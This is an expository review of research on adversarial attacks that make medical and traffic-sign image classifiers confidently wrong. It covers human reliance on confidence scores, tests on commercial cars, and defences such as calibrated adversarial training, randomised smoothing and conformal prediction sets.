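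Random checks would limit the damage, since the score doesn't affect which photographs are checked. If the dermatologist also reviews a random 5 per cent of the confident "mole" results, she would see about 50 of the 1,000 altered photographs. That would probably expose a large campaign, but a single altered photograph would still have a 95 per cent chance of escaping review.

### Reasons to alter a medical image

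The motives given in the literature for attacking medical classifiers are mostly financial. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) describes a healthcare economy in which fraud is already widespread, and predicts that algorithms will probably make reimbursement decisions. It compares attacks on such algorithms to upcoding, which often involves finding subtle combinations of billing codes that affect a payment. It also considers drug trials in which an algorithm judges patients' images, and the people running the trial could bias the result by altering the images. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) also gives insurance fraud and false reimbursement claims as examples.

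In these cases the insurer or the regulator reads the score, and the risky label is often the serious one, such as melanoma. If an insurer automatically pays to remove any lesion labelled melanoma with at least 0.90 confidence, it would pay when a false label meets that threshold but might investigate one with lower confidence. The clinic's rule of sending every suspected melanoma to a dermatologist would not protect the insurer if the clinic itself had altered the picture.

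A qualified person who looks at an invisibly perturbed image can still see what it shows. *Jekyll* (2021) proposes an attack that uses a generative model to make visible changes to a medical image, so that both the classifier and a medical professional draw the wrong conclusion. The attacker then has less need for a high confidence score to keep a specialist from looking at the image.

### When people see the score

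Many tools would show a person the label and the score instead of applying a fixed threshold. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested how a displayed score changes people's decisions. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants had to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. In each of 40 cases, they made a guess, received some information from a model and then chose between their answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each right final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

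Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as the number of times out of ten that it would be right. When the score was below 80 per cent, seeing it made little difference to how often they chose the model's answer over their own. When it was above 80 per cent, they chose the model's answer significantly more often than participants who saw no score. The same pattern appeared when participants saw the score but not the prediction and had to decide whether to hand the case to the model. They used the score much as a triage system uses a confidence threshold.

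Final accuracy did not improve significantly. The participants alone were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model. Their guesses were no better than the model's when its confidence was low, and they rarely disagreed with it when its confidence was high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores might help more when the person has information the model lacks, as a dermatologist often would.

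The scores in this experiment were well calibrated, so it made sense to follow the high ones. People relied on the scores most when they were high, and an attacker who attaches 0.97 to a wrong label exploits that reliance. But Zhang and colleagues did not show anyone a false score, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would have noticed one.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested something closer to an overconfidence attack. Its 1,224 participants predicted, with help from a model, whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. For one set of participants, the model was right on 11 of the first 20 cases. Some of them saw confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, while others saw the same predictions with scores between 0.8 and 1, so the second group was using a badly overconfident model.

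High confidence scores raised participants' belief that the predictions were right by an average of 7.2 percentage points, but had much less effect on what participants did. The difference in how often they switched to the model's answer was 0.15 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.31), and there was no sign of a change in their reported trust in the model. Telling participants that the model had been 90 per cent accurate in earlier tests, instead of 60, increased switching by 5.5 points. After participants learned how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases, its confidence still had no reliable effect on whether they followed it.

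Obadinma and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people rely more on a model when its scores are high. That describes Zhang and colleagues' result fairly but overstates Rechkemmer and Yin's. The designs may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' participants who saw scores each saw the full range from 50 to 100 per cent, so a high score could stand out, while each of Rechkemmer and Yin's saw only low scores or only high ones. A clinical tool would usually show a mixture. An attack on a few of its images would be more like Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and an attack that raised every score would be more like Rechkemmer and Yin's.

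People seem to be worse at monitoring a model that is always confident. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 participants monitored a model that sorted images. They did better when its confidence followed its accuracy than when it was highly confident whether or not it was right.

Dermatologists may be harder to mislead than Mechanical Turk workers guessing incomes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's confidence in their own answers before they saw an AI's, and found that each extra point of self-confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. If someone would otherwise adopt the AI's answer 60 per cent of the time, one more point would reduce that to about 47 per cent. A dermatologist who is sure that a lesion is a melanoma might well overrule a classifier that confidently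 labels it a mole. This protection would be weakest on ambiguous lesions, where a second opinion from software is most tempting.

### After people discover the errors

People who learn that a model was confidently wrong may stop relying on it even when it is right. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game, played by 297 people across all versions. Players saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and immediately learned the truth. The questions were fictional, so players could not look up the answers and had only the AI's confidence to go on.

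The control group answered 60 ordinary questions, on which the AI was right about 70 per cent of the time. Another group got 10 ordinary questions, then five on which the AI was wrong with 70 to 100 per cent confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group. When the researchers instead compared each player's bets before and after the errors, they found a drop of 1.4 cents. Five correct answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

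Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Earnings from question 19 on | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

Five errors cut players' later earnings by about a quarter. By the end of the game, those players judged the AI's answers almost as well as the control group did, so much of their loss came from betting too little on correct judgements. A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. Each group had only 27 to 40 players, which may be why the last column is so irregular.

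The loss of trust also spread from one type of question to another. When the confident errors involved only mathematics or only trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. If clinicians react the same way, a few confident errors about moles could make them discount the software's advice on other lesions.

Two features of the game probably made the reaction stronger than it would be in a clinic. First, on ordinary questions, the AI's confidence was between 45 and 85 per cent when it was right and between 20 and 55 per cent when it was wrong. Before the five errors, any score above 55 per cent meant a right answer, and some of the errors had scores higher than players had seen before. Second, players found out immediately that the AI was wrong. A clinic may learn of a missed melanoma months later, or never, and until then its staff have no reason to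 trust the AI less.

The damage did not show up in expected calibration error (ECE), the usual calibration measure. Dhuliawala and colleagues report nearly the same ECE for every group, between 0.28 and 0.30 per cent. These figures are probably fractions rather than percentages, because the score ranges for ordinary questions imply an ECE of about 27 per cent. A few confident errors barely change an average over all predictions, even when they change how people use the system.

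### From a road sign to a car's reaction

A car's camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches. An object detector marks the regions of each picture that seem to contain a sign, gives each region a class and a score, and discards regions that score below a threshold. A hiding attack keeps a real sign's score below the threshold so that the detector discards it. An appearing attack makes the detector report a sign that isn't there, and a misclassification attack makes it label one sign as another. These last two attacks need a score high enough to pass the threshold.

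Software that tracks a sign over several pictures can ignore a brief error, but if it averages scores, a high score for the wrong label helps the attacker. Suppose the tracker accepts a label whose average score over ten pictures is at least 0.5, and the wrong label scores zero whenever the attack fails. If each successful picture gives the wrong label 0.97, six successes are enough. If each gives only 0.55, all ten have to succeed. A high score would give the attacker no such advantage if the tracker only counted labels.

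Combining the camera with other sources, known as sensor fusion, can also catch a wrong label. Radar can't read a speed limit sign, but a digital map can supply the limit. Suppose the camera reports a limit of 80 with a confidence of 0.97, while the map gives 30 and is right 95 per cent of the time. If the software treats the two sources as independent and considers only these two limits, the camera's odds of 32 to 1 for 80 outweigh the map's odds of 19 to 1 for 30, and the combined probability of 80 is 63 per cent. If the camera's confidence were 0.55, that probability would be 6 per cent. A fusion rule that treats the camera's score as a true probability can therefore let a confident error override a correct map.

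It is unclear how many cars combine sources in this way. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer traffic-sign recognition and found that 12 mentioned only the camera as a source. The manufacturers may use fusion without advertising it.

### Tests on cars

Printed attacks predate these tests. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues presented attacks that used stickers and posters to hide stop signs from object detectors, or to make the detectors report stop signs that weren't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. According to the paper, altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions, and the attackers did not have access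 to the inner workings of the car's software.

In a 2025 security conference paper, Wang and colleagues tested more widely. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models and drove them at 5 miles an hour towards altered signs on the roof of an empty car park. They rebuilt three hiding attacks, by Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022), and used two public detectors, one of which contained a ResNet-50, to design the stickers. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs, so with two detectors there were ten combinations for each attack. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

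| Hiding attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times, and each gave the same result all three times. Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car model, so an attack that always works on one model can fail on all the others. The attack with the highest published transfer rate performed worst in these tests.

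The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands.

### One detection can be enough

Wang and colleagues also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is removed. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still registered the sign, and kept it in memory until the car had passed the place where it had been.

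This makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Let d be the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to store a detection. The car then has about m = d/(v × t) chances to store the sign. If the attack works with probability f at each chance, independently of the others, then

a hiding attack succeeds with probability f^m

an appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m

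With f = 0.5 and five chances, the hiding attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time and the appearing attack 97 per cent. To hide a sign, an attacker must keep its score low for the whole approach, but an added sign needs a score above the threshold only once, for long enough to be stored.

When Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements on research detectors, the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' hiding attack fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. For Zhao and colleagues' attacks, they calculated success rates of 45.1 per cent for hiding a sign and 87.6 per cent for adding one, which fell to 12.4 and 64.2 per cent on detectors the attacker had no access to. Wang and colleagues did not try sign-adding attacks on the commercial cars.

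The results depend heavily on t, which the tests did not measure exactly. One second was long enough for three cars to store a sign, but a shorter time might also have been enough. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. With f = 0.9, a hiding attack would succeed 79 per cent of the time if t were one second, and 9 per cent if t were a tenth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second.

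The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A poster that fools a car at 20 metres may be more likely to fool it at 15 metres, and the all-or-nothing results on the roof suggest that success depends more on the car than on chance. If the outcomes at different distances were always the same, hiding and appearing attacks would succeed equally often, and the memory would make no difference.

Memory doesn't explain the pattern across the four cars either. The only model without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign recognition, while the model that failed twice had it. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be one major factor in the attacks' low success rates, but differences between the cars' detectors probably matter at least as much.

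They left misclassification attacks, the case closest to a confident wrong label, for later work, so the effect on these cars is still an open question. If a car keeps the first sign it stores, the attack has to work while the sign is still far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the car has to read the false speed limit at the closest range. For a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternately or together.

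The worst outcome in these tests was a missing symbol on a dashboard, and participants in the user studies lost at most a few dollars. None of the experiments recorded a crash or an injured patient, and predictions of such harm are still conjecture. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) states that a car may read a stop sign with stickers as a yield sign, and that small changes to an X-ray could make a diagnostic system miss a tumour. Its attack experiments used two image classifiers, not a vehicle or a clinical system.

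### Cheaper ways to get the same label

Justin Gilmer and colleagues in 2018, and Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues in 2022, objected that real attackers rarely need gradients or invisible changes. A fraudster who wants a confident "melanoma" could submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma, which the network would probably label correctly with a high score. A vandal can cover a stop sign or put up an ordinary one where it doesn't belong. The sign may only need to be there briefly, since three cars in the memory test registered an ordinary sign that had stood beside them for as little as a second.

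*Jekyll* supports the part of the objection about invisibility. An attacker who has to convince a doctor as well as a classifier needs to change the picture visibly.

The best reason to worry about adversarial perturbations when simpler attacks exist is that an organisation can check for the simpler ones. The 2018 paper on medical systems makes this point about drug trials. Verifying that each image came from the right patient would stop staff from swapping photographs, but they could still tilt the results by slightly perturbing the right ones. Similarly, other drivers may report a missing stop sign, but one with a few odd stickers still looks like a stop sign to them and may stay up for months.

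Attackers who lack access to a system's gradients can build attacks on public networks, and these sometimes transfer. But only 2 of 30 combinations succeeded in Wang and colleagues' tests, so an attacker who didn't know which car would come along would do better with an ordinary sign. Sophisticated attacks make more sense against a medical or insurance system that accepts many submissions, checks where each image came from and automatically approves those with high scores. The attacker can keep trying and, by controlling the score, can determine whether a person ever looks at the picture.

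## Training a network to lose confidence under attack

A confidence threshold stops an attack only if the altered picture gets a low score. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tried to train networks to give altered pictures low scores. The network only has to be unsure about an altered picture, not classify it correctly, so that the system abstains or asks a person.

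### Labels that fade as the picture changes

Ordinary adversarial training repeatedly searches within the perturbation budget for the change that most reduces the network's confidence in the true class, then trains the network to classify the altered picture correctly. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves back to the nearest allowed picture whenever a step exceeds the budget. The training label assigns 100 per cent probability to the true class, however large the change.

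Stutz and colleagues suspected that this label explains why the protection ends so abruptly. The network learns to be certain everywhere inside the budget and learns nothing about pictures beyond it, so an attacker can often find confident errors just outside. Their method makes two changes to the loop. The search now maximises the confidence in any wrong class, and the label moves towards a uniform distribution as the altered picture gets further from the original. With K classes,

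label = λ × (100 per cent for the true class) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − size of the change / budget)^ρ

The size is the L-infinity norm, and λ is zero for any change as large as the budget. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the label fade quickly. With ten classes and a budget of 0.03, the labels are:

| Size of the change | In grey levels | λ | Label for the true class |
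|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 5% of the budget | 0.4 | 0.60 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.35 | 41% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.11 | 20% |
| 50% | 3.8 | 0.001 | 10% |
| 100% | 7.7 | 0 | 10% |

Half of each training batch consists of unaltered pictures with ordinary labels, which keeps the network confident on them. From about half the budget onwards, the label of an altered picture is nearly flat. Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network would extend this flat stretch beyond the budget and also give low confidence to larger changes and to changes measured by other norms. The training doesn't enforce this, because it includes no such pictures.

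The fading label also avoids a conflict that lowers accuracy in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose the data consist of two points exactly one budget apart, with different labels, and 90 per cent of the data lie at the first point. Ordinary adversarial training moves each point onto the other, so the network is trained on both labels at both points. The best it can do is give both points the more common label, for an error of 10 per cent. With fading labels, a point moved by the whole budget is labelled as equally likely to be either class, so the unaltered data determine the prediction and the error is zero. On CIFAR-10, the error on clean pictures was 10.1 per cent with the new method, 16.6 per cent with ordinary adversarial training on half-clean batches, and 8.3 per cent with no defence.

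### Attacking the score

An attack that only tries to change the label would make this defence look better than it is, since it might stop at a wrong answer that the threshold rejects. Stutz and colleagues therefore attacked their own networks by maximising the confidence in any wrong class. Their program kept a step only if it raised that confidence, and otherwise tried a shorter one. They ran up to seven attacks for each norm, with as many as 50 random starts and 5,000 iterations, and used the most confident wrong answer the attacks found for each picture.

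They set the threshold so that the network rejected at most 1 per cent of the clean pictures it classified correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, this threshold was about 0.6. They then measured

robust error = (pictures with an allowed change that gives an accepted wrong answer) / (pictures with an allowed change that gives any accepted answer)

Leaving a picture unaltered counts as an allowed change of size zero. These are the results, in per cent, for ordinary adversarial training with the same kind of threshold and for the confidence-calibrated version. The larger budget was 0.4 instead of 0.3 on MNIST, and 0.06 instead of 0.03 on the other two datasets.

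| Dataset | Training | Clean error | Training budget | Larger budget | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.0 | 1.7 | 100.0 | 81.5 |
| MNIST | Calibrated | 0.1 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 2.5 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 |
| SVHN | Calibrated | 2.1 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibrated | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 |

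On MNIST, confidence also stayed low at the larger perturbation budget, where ordinary adversarial training failed completely. But on CIFAR-10, an attacker with a budget of 0.06 could still get a confident wrong answer accepted for more than 90% of images.

The method did best on images made from random noise. Stutz and colleagues started with noise and perturbed it to maximise the network's confidence, staying within the perturbation budget used in training, much as Hein and colleagues had done. The calibrated networks rejected all of these images on all three datasets, while the networks with ordinary adversarial training accepted between 75 and 100 per cent of them.

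The errors in the L2 column must be too low for SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their pictures have 3,072 pixel values, so a change of at most 0.03 per value has an L2 norm of at most 0.03 × √3,072, or 1.66. The L2 attacks had a budget of 2, so they could have used every change that the L-infinity attacks found. Allowing for the small effect of the different denominators, the L2 error should be at least about 38 per cent on SVHN and 61 per cent on CIFAR-10. The reported figures are 29.0 and 52.2 per cent, so the L2 attacks must have missed many successful changes.

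Other results also suggest that the search had difficulty finding errors. On SVHN, the most successful of 84 attack runs gave a robust error of 23.6 per cent, while all the runs together gave 39.1 per cent. For ordinary adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1 and 56.0 per cent. Stutz and colleagues conclude that their network is harder to attack. But if each run misses many errors that other runs find, all 84 together have probably missed some too.

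### A stronger attack

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, retested the defence with a larger collection of attacks adapted to it. A picture is "safe" here if the network either correctly classified or rejected each altered version. On CIFAR-10, their version of the original attack left 43.7 per cent of pictures safe at the training budget and 38.2 per cent at twice that budget. Their stronger attacks reduced these shares to 27.7 and 8.8 per cent.

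The next table gives the share of unsafe pictures. Chen and colleagues also count a picture as unsafe if the network rejects or misclassifies the unaltered version. They set the thresholds to reject 1 per cent of correctly classified unaltered pictures on MNIST and 5 per cent on the other datasets. The consistency check in the last row is their own defence.

| Defence | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
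|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated training, threshold | 16.8% | 24.5% | 54.7% | 94.5% | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, threshold | 8.4% | 100% | 53.9% | 88.2% | 50.0% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, consistency check | 3.9% | 9.6% | 44.2% | 85.3% | 43.3% | 82.9% |

The biggest change from the original results is on SVHN at the larger budget. Stutz and colleagues reported a robust error of 53.1 per cent there, while Chen and colleagues found 94.5 per cent unsafe, even though their threshold rejected more pictures. Their slightly larger budget and stricter definition can explain only a small part of the difference.

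On both colour-image datasets, ordinary adversarial training with a threshold now did at least as well as the calibrated version at both budgets. The calibrated version keeps its advantage at a larger budget only on MNIST. Chen and colleagues tested only L-infinity attacks, so it may also keep its advantage against attacks in other norms, though the impossible L2 figures give little reason to rely on the reported size of that advantage.

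### When the attacker wants a rejection

If a defence rejects attacked pictures, an attacker can also cause trouble by triggering rejections. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign and then needs a person to step in. On MNIST, the calibrated network rejected only 1.82 per cent of clean pictures, but for 99.3 per cent of the test pictures they found a change of 0.02 or less (about five grey levels) that made the network reject the picture. The network had been trained to handle changes of up to 0.3.

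The training labels cause these rejections. In the ten-class example with a budget of 0.03, a change of one grey level lowers the true class's label to 32 per cent, far below SVHN's threshold of 0.6. A network that has learned these labels well will reject pictures with very small adversarial changes, even when it would still classify them correctly. The underconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues has the same effect on an ordinary network, but this training makes the attack easier.

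For every CIFAR-10 test picture, Chen and colleagues could either get a wrong answer accepted within the budget of eight grey levels, or force a rejection or an error with a change of at most 0.4 of a grey level. Rounding to an ordinary image file would erase a change that small. At the larger budget, however, the limit for forcing a rejection or an error was 0.8 of a grey level, and rounding can turn a change of that size into a full level.

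Their consistency check rejects fewer of the slightly altered pictures. It uses an adversarially trained network, searches near each incoming picture for a change that would flip the label, and rejects the picture if it finds one. Suppose every clean picture is at least three quarters of a budget from the decision boundary, and the check rejects anything within a quarter of a budget of that boundary. A picture changed by up to half the budget is then still far enough away to pass with the right label. A larger change may move the picture across the boundary, but by at most a quarter of the budget, so the check rejects the picture.

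In real networks, many pictures start closer to the boundary than this. The check left the smallest share of pictures unsafe on all three datasets, but 43.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures were still unsafe at the training budget. The search on each incoming CIFAR-10 picture takes ten gradient steps, so the check needs many times more computation than reading a score.

### Ordinary adversarial training and wrong answers

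Ordinary adversarial training also lowers confidence, though that isn't its purpose. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained networks had lower average confidence in their wrong answers, including those on unaltered pictures. They were usually less confident in their right answers too.

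On clean pictures, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks became more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the adversarially trained networks' scores still distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Grabinski and colleagues also report mean calibration errors (ECE) on clean CIFAR-10 pictures of 67 per cent for the ordinary networks and 19 per cent for the others. The 67 per cent figure is not believable as an ECE, because a network's ECE can't exceed the average distance between each score and 1 (for a right answer) or 0 (for a wrong one). For a typical network that is 92 per cent accurate with a mean confidence of 96 per cent, this distance is at most 0.92 − 0.96 + 2 × 0.08, or 12 per cent. The finding about wrong answers doesn't depend on these figures.

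The evidence on ImageNet is limited and partly contradictory. Grabinski and colleagues tested a handful of adversarially trained networks and found that they were less overconfident and had lower ECE than an ordinary network. Emde and colleagues instead found higher ECE in their adversarially trained ResNet50, which was underconfident before any attack. A network can become less confident in its wrong answers and still be worse calibrated if it also loses too much confidence in its right answers.

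Against Square Attack, which changes random patches, the confidence scores of ordinary networks distinguished wrong answers from right ones almost as well as those of adversarially trained networks. Grabinski and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training fits the gradient attacks used in training and generalises poorly to other attacks. A simpler possible explanation is that Square Attack, as they describe it, stops when the label flips. An attacker who wanted a high score would continue, but stopping there tends to leave wrong answers with low scores on any network, much as DeepFool does.

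When Stutz and colleagues continued the attack to seek high confidence, the threshold protected an adversarially trained network much less. On CIFAR-10, wrong answers passed the threshold for 47.6 per cent of the pictures that the network had originally classified correctly. Low confidence under PGD is therefore weak evidence that a network will also have low confidence under an attack that aims for high confidence.

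### What smoothing can prove about a score

All of these results depend on how well somebody searched for attacks. *Certified* defences offer proofs that can rule out every attack within a budget, including attacks that nobody has invented. The most widely used certified defence for large networks is randomised smoothing.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a version in which the program adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, the network labels each copy, and the program picks the most common label. A small change to the picture can shift only a limited share of the labels, because the noisy copies of the original and altered pictures overlap heavily. If at least a share p of the copies get the top label, no change with an L2 norm below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which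 a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. This limit is called the certified radius, and it is 0.41 when σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95.

A copy that the network labels with 51 per cent confidence counts as much as one it labels with 99 per cent, so this certificate covers only the label. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the softmax scores of the noisy copies instead. If a class has an average score of p, then after any change of L2 size R its average score lies between

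Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

The upper limit is the one that constrains a targeted attack. Suppose the target class starts with an average score of 2 per cent:

| Size of the change | Highest possible score for the target |
|---|---|
| σ | 15% |
| 2σ | 48% |
| 3σ | 83% |
| 3.7σ | 95% |

The operator doesn't need the original picture to use these limits, since the distance between two pictures is the same in both directions. If a submitted picture gets an average score of 97 per cent for some class, and the attacker can have changed it by at most σ, the original picture's average score for that class was at least 81 per cent. With changes of that size, an attacker can make the smoothed classifier very confident in a wrong answer only if the original picture already had a high score for that answer.

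Kumar and colleagues also derive tighter limits from the whole distribution of the noisy scores. Suppose the average is 0.55. The simple formula assumes the worst case, in which about half the copies score 1 and the others score 0, so a change of size σ could lower the average to 0.19. If the program finds that 99 per cent of the copies score at least 0.5, the same change can't bring the average below 0.45. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using this information gave significantly larger certified radii. The theorem gives both upper and lower limits, but the tests covered only the lower ones, which guarantee that a confident answer stays confident.

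These guarantees apply only to the average score over noisy copies, not to the score that ResNet50 gives the picture itself. They limit how far the average can move, but it may still be wrong. Estimating it takes many passes through the network and carries a small chance of error. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, and the average is useful only if the network can still classify pictures with that much noise. At this noise level, 3.7σ is an L2 norm of 0.92. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour picture by one grey level already gives an L2 norm of 1.5, so the table gives no useful bound for such a change.

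### Bounds on calibration

Emde and colleagues use limits of this kind to bound the Brier score and ECE of a whole set of predictions, but not the error in any single confidence score. They also train networks on their own calibration attacks and report that this can improve calibration.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to avoid smoothing altogether, so that a hospital could check a network it already uses. They divide medical pictures into bins by confidence and, for each bin, bound the gap between accuracy and average confidence after a change of L2 size R:

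bound = gap on clean pictures + √(ln 40 / 2m) + L × R

The middle term allows for sampling error with m pictures in the bin, and is 14 percentage points for 100 pictures and 4 for 1,000. L is the greatest length of the confidence score's gradient among the bin's pictures.

The paper's certificate isn't a strict proof, because the gradient at a picture gives the slope only at that point, and the score may change faster a short distance away. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the certificate a first-order approximation. The formula also has no term for answers that change from right to wrong. Above 50 per cent confidence it doesn't need one, because the label can't change unless the confidence first drops to 50 per cent or less, which would take the picture out of its bin. In lower bins, the label can change while the confidence stays the same.

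In tests of three sizes of vision transformer with R = 0.1, between 90 and 99 per cent of the bins stayed within the bound when the test pictures resembled those used for calibration. When the test pictures differed from the calibration pictures, the share was sometimes as low as 20 per cent. The bounds were also loose. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the measured gap by 32 to 50 percentage points on average, so they often allowed very large errors.

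The tests used random noise and attacks on the label but no attacks on calibration, so they probably understate how often an informed attacker could break the bound. The perturbation budget was also small. Even on a 28-by-28-pixel colour image, an L2 norm of 0.1 spread evenly changes each value by about half a grey level.

### Sets of answers that keep their coverage

A classifier can also express doubt by reporting several classes. Conformal prediction chooses this set so that it contains the true class with a stated probability, such as 90 per cent. The operator finds a threshold τ that the true class's score reaches on about 90 per cent of labelled calibration pictures, then reports every class whose score reaches τ on a new picture.

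The guarantee requires the new picture to be exchangeable with the calibration pictures, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. An attacked picture is not. Gendler and colleagues proposed prediction sets in 2022 that keep their coverage under perturbation. One way to build them follows from the smoothing limits above. If the true class had an average score of at least τ before the attack, then after a change of size R it still has at least

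τ′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − R/σ)

The operator therefore reports every class whose smoothed score is at least τ′. With τ = 0.30, τ′ is 0.15 when R is half of σ and 0.06 when R equals σ. Since the scores sum to one, the set can contain at most 3 classes without protection, 6 when R is half of σ, and 15 when R equals σ. An attacker who spreads the probability over many classes can make the sets too large to be helpful, which sends more cases to people.

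The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all pictures, so the error rate among single-class sets can be higher than 10 per cent. If only 20 per cent of pictures get a single-class set, up to half of those sets could be wrong without breaking the guarantee, because they would make up only 10 per cent of all pictures. A clinic whose system acts only on single-class sets would need to measure or bound their error rate separately.

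### When a second signal adds something

Many detectors test whether a network's answer stays the same after harmless changes to the picture. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, asked whether such tests improve on the network's own confidence score. They applied six mild changes to each picture: a rotation of two degrees, more brightness, more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the label stays the same with how much the confidence changes.

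On clean pictures, it separated right from wrong answers less well than the softmax score, with an average AUROC of 0.819 compared with 0.876 across four convolutional networks (including ResNet-50) and four datasets. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

A short argument explains this result. Let the predicted class lead the runner-up by a margin m. To flip the label, a change has to lower the predicted class's logit and raise another, or do enough of one of these, to close a gap of at least m. The shortest way in Euclidean terms is to move each logit by m/2, which is a distance of m/√2. So a flip is possible only if

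m ≤ √2 × (the distance that the logits move)

With a margin of 4, the logits have to move at least 2.8 to change the label. Whether the label changes therefore depends on the margin, which the softmax score already largely reflects, and on how far the logits move. Among pictures with similar margins, that distance separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.515, so testing for label changes added almost no information beyond the softmax score.

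The situation changes when something has corrupted the score itself. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and measured how well each signal separated clean pictures from attacked ones:

| Budget | Softmax score | Consistency score | Movement of internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

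The attack made wrong answers more confident than ordinary right ones, so softmax did much worse than chance, as Pang and colleagues had found with the Carlini and Wagner attack. The mild changes partly undid the perturbation and revealed which pictures had been attacked. The consistency score also beat the margin on pictures with added noise, where confidence was again badly inflated. But a combined score trained on clean pictures, or on other kinds of damage, gained almost nothing on noisy pictures.

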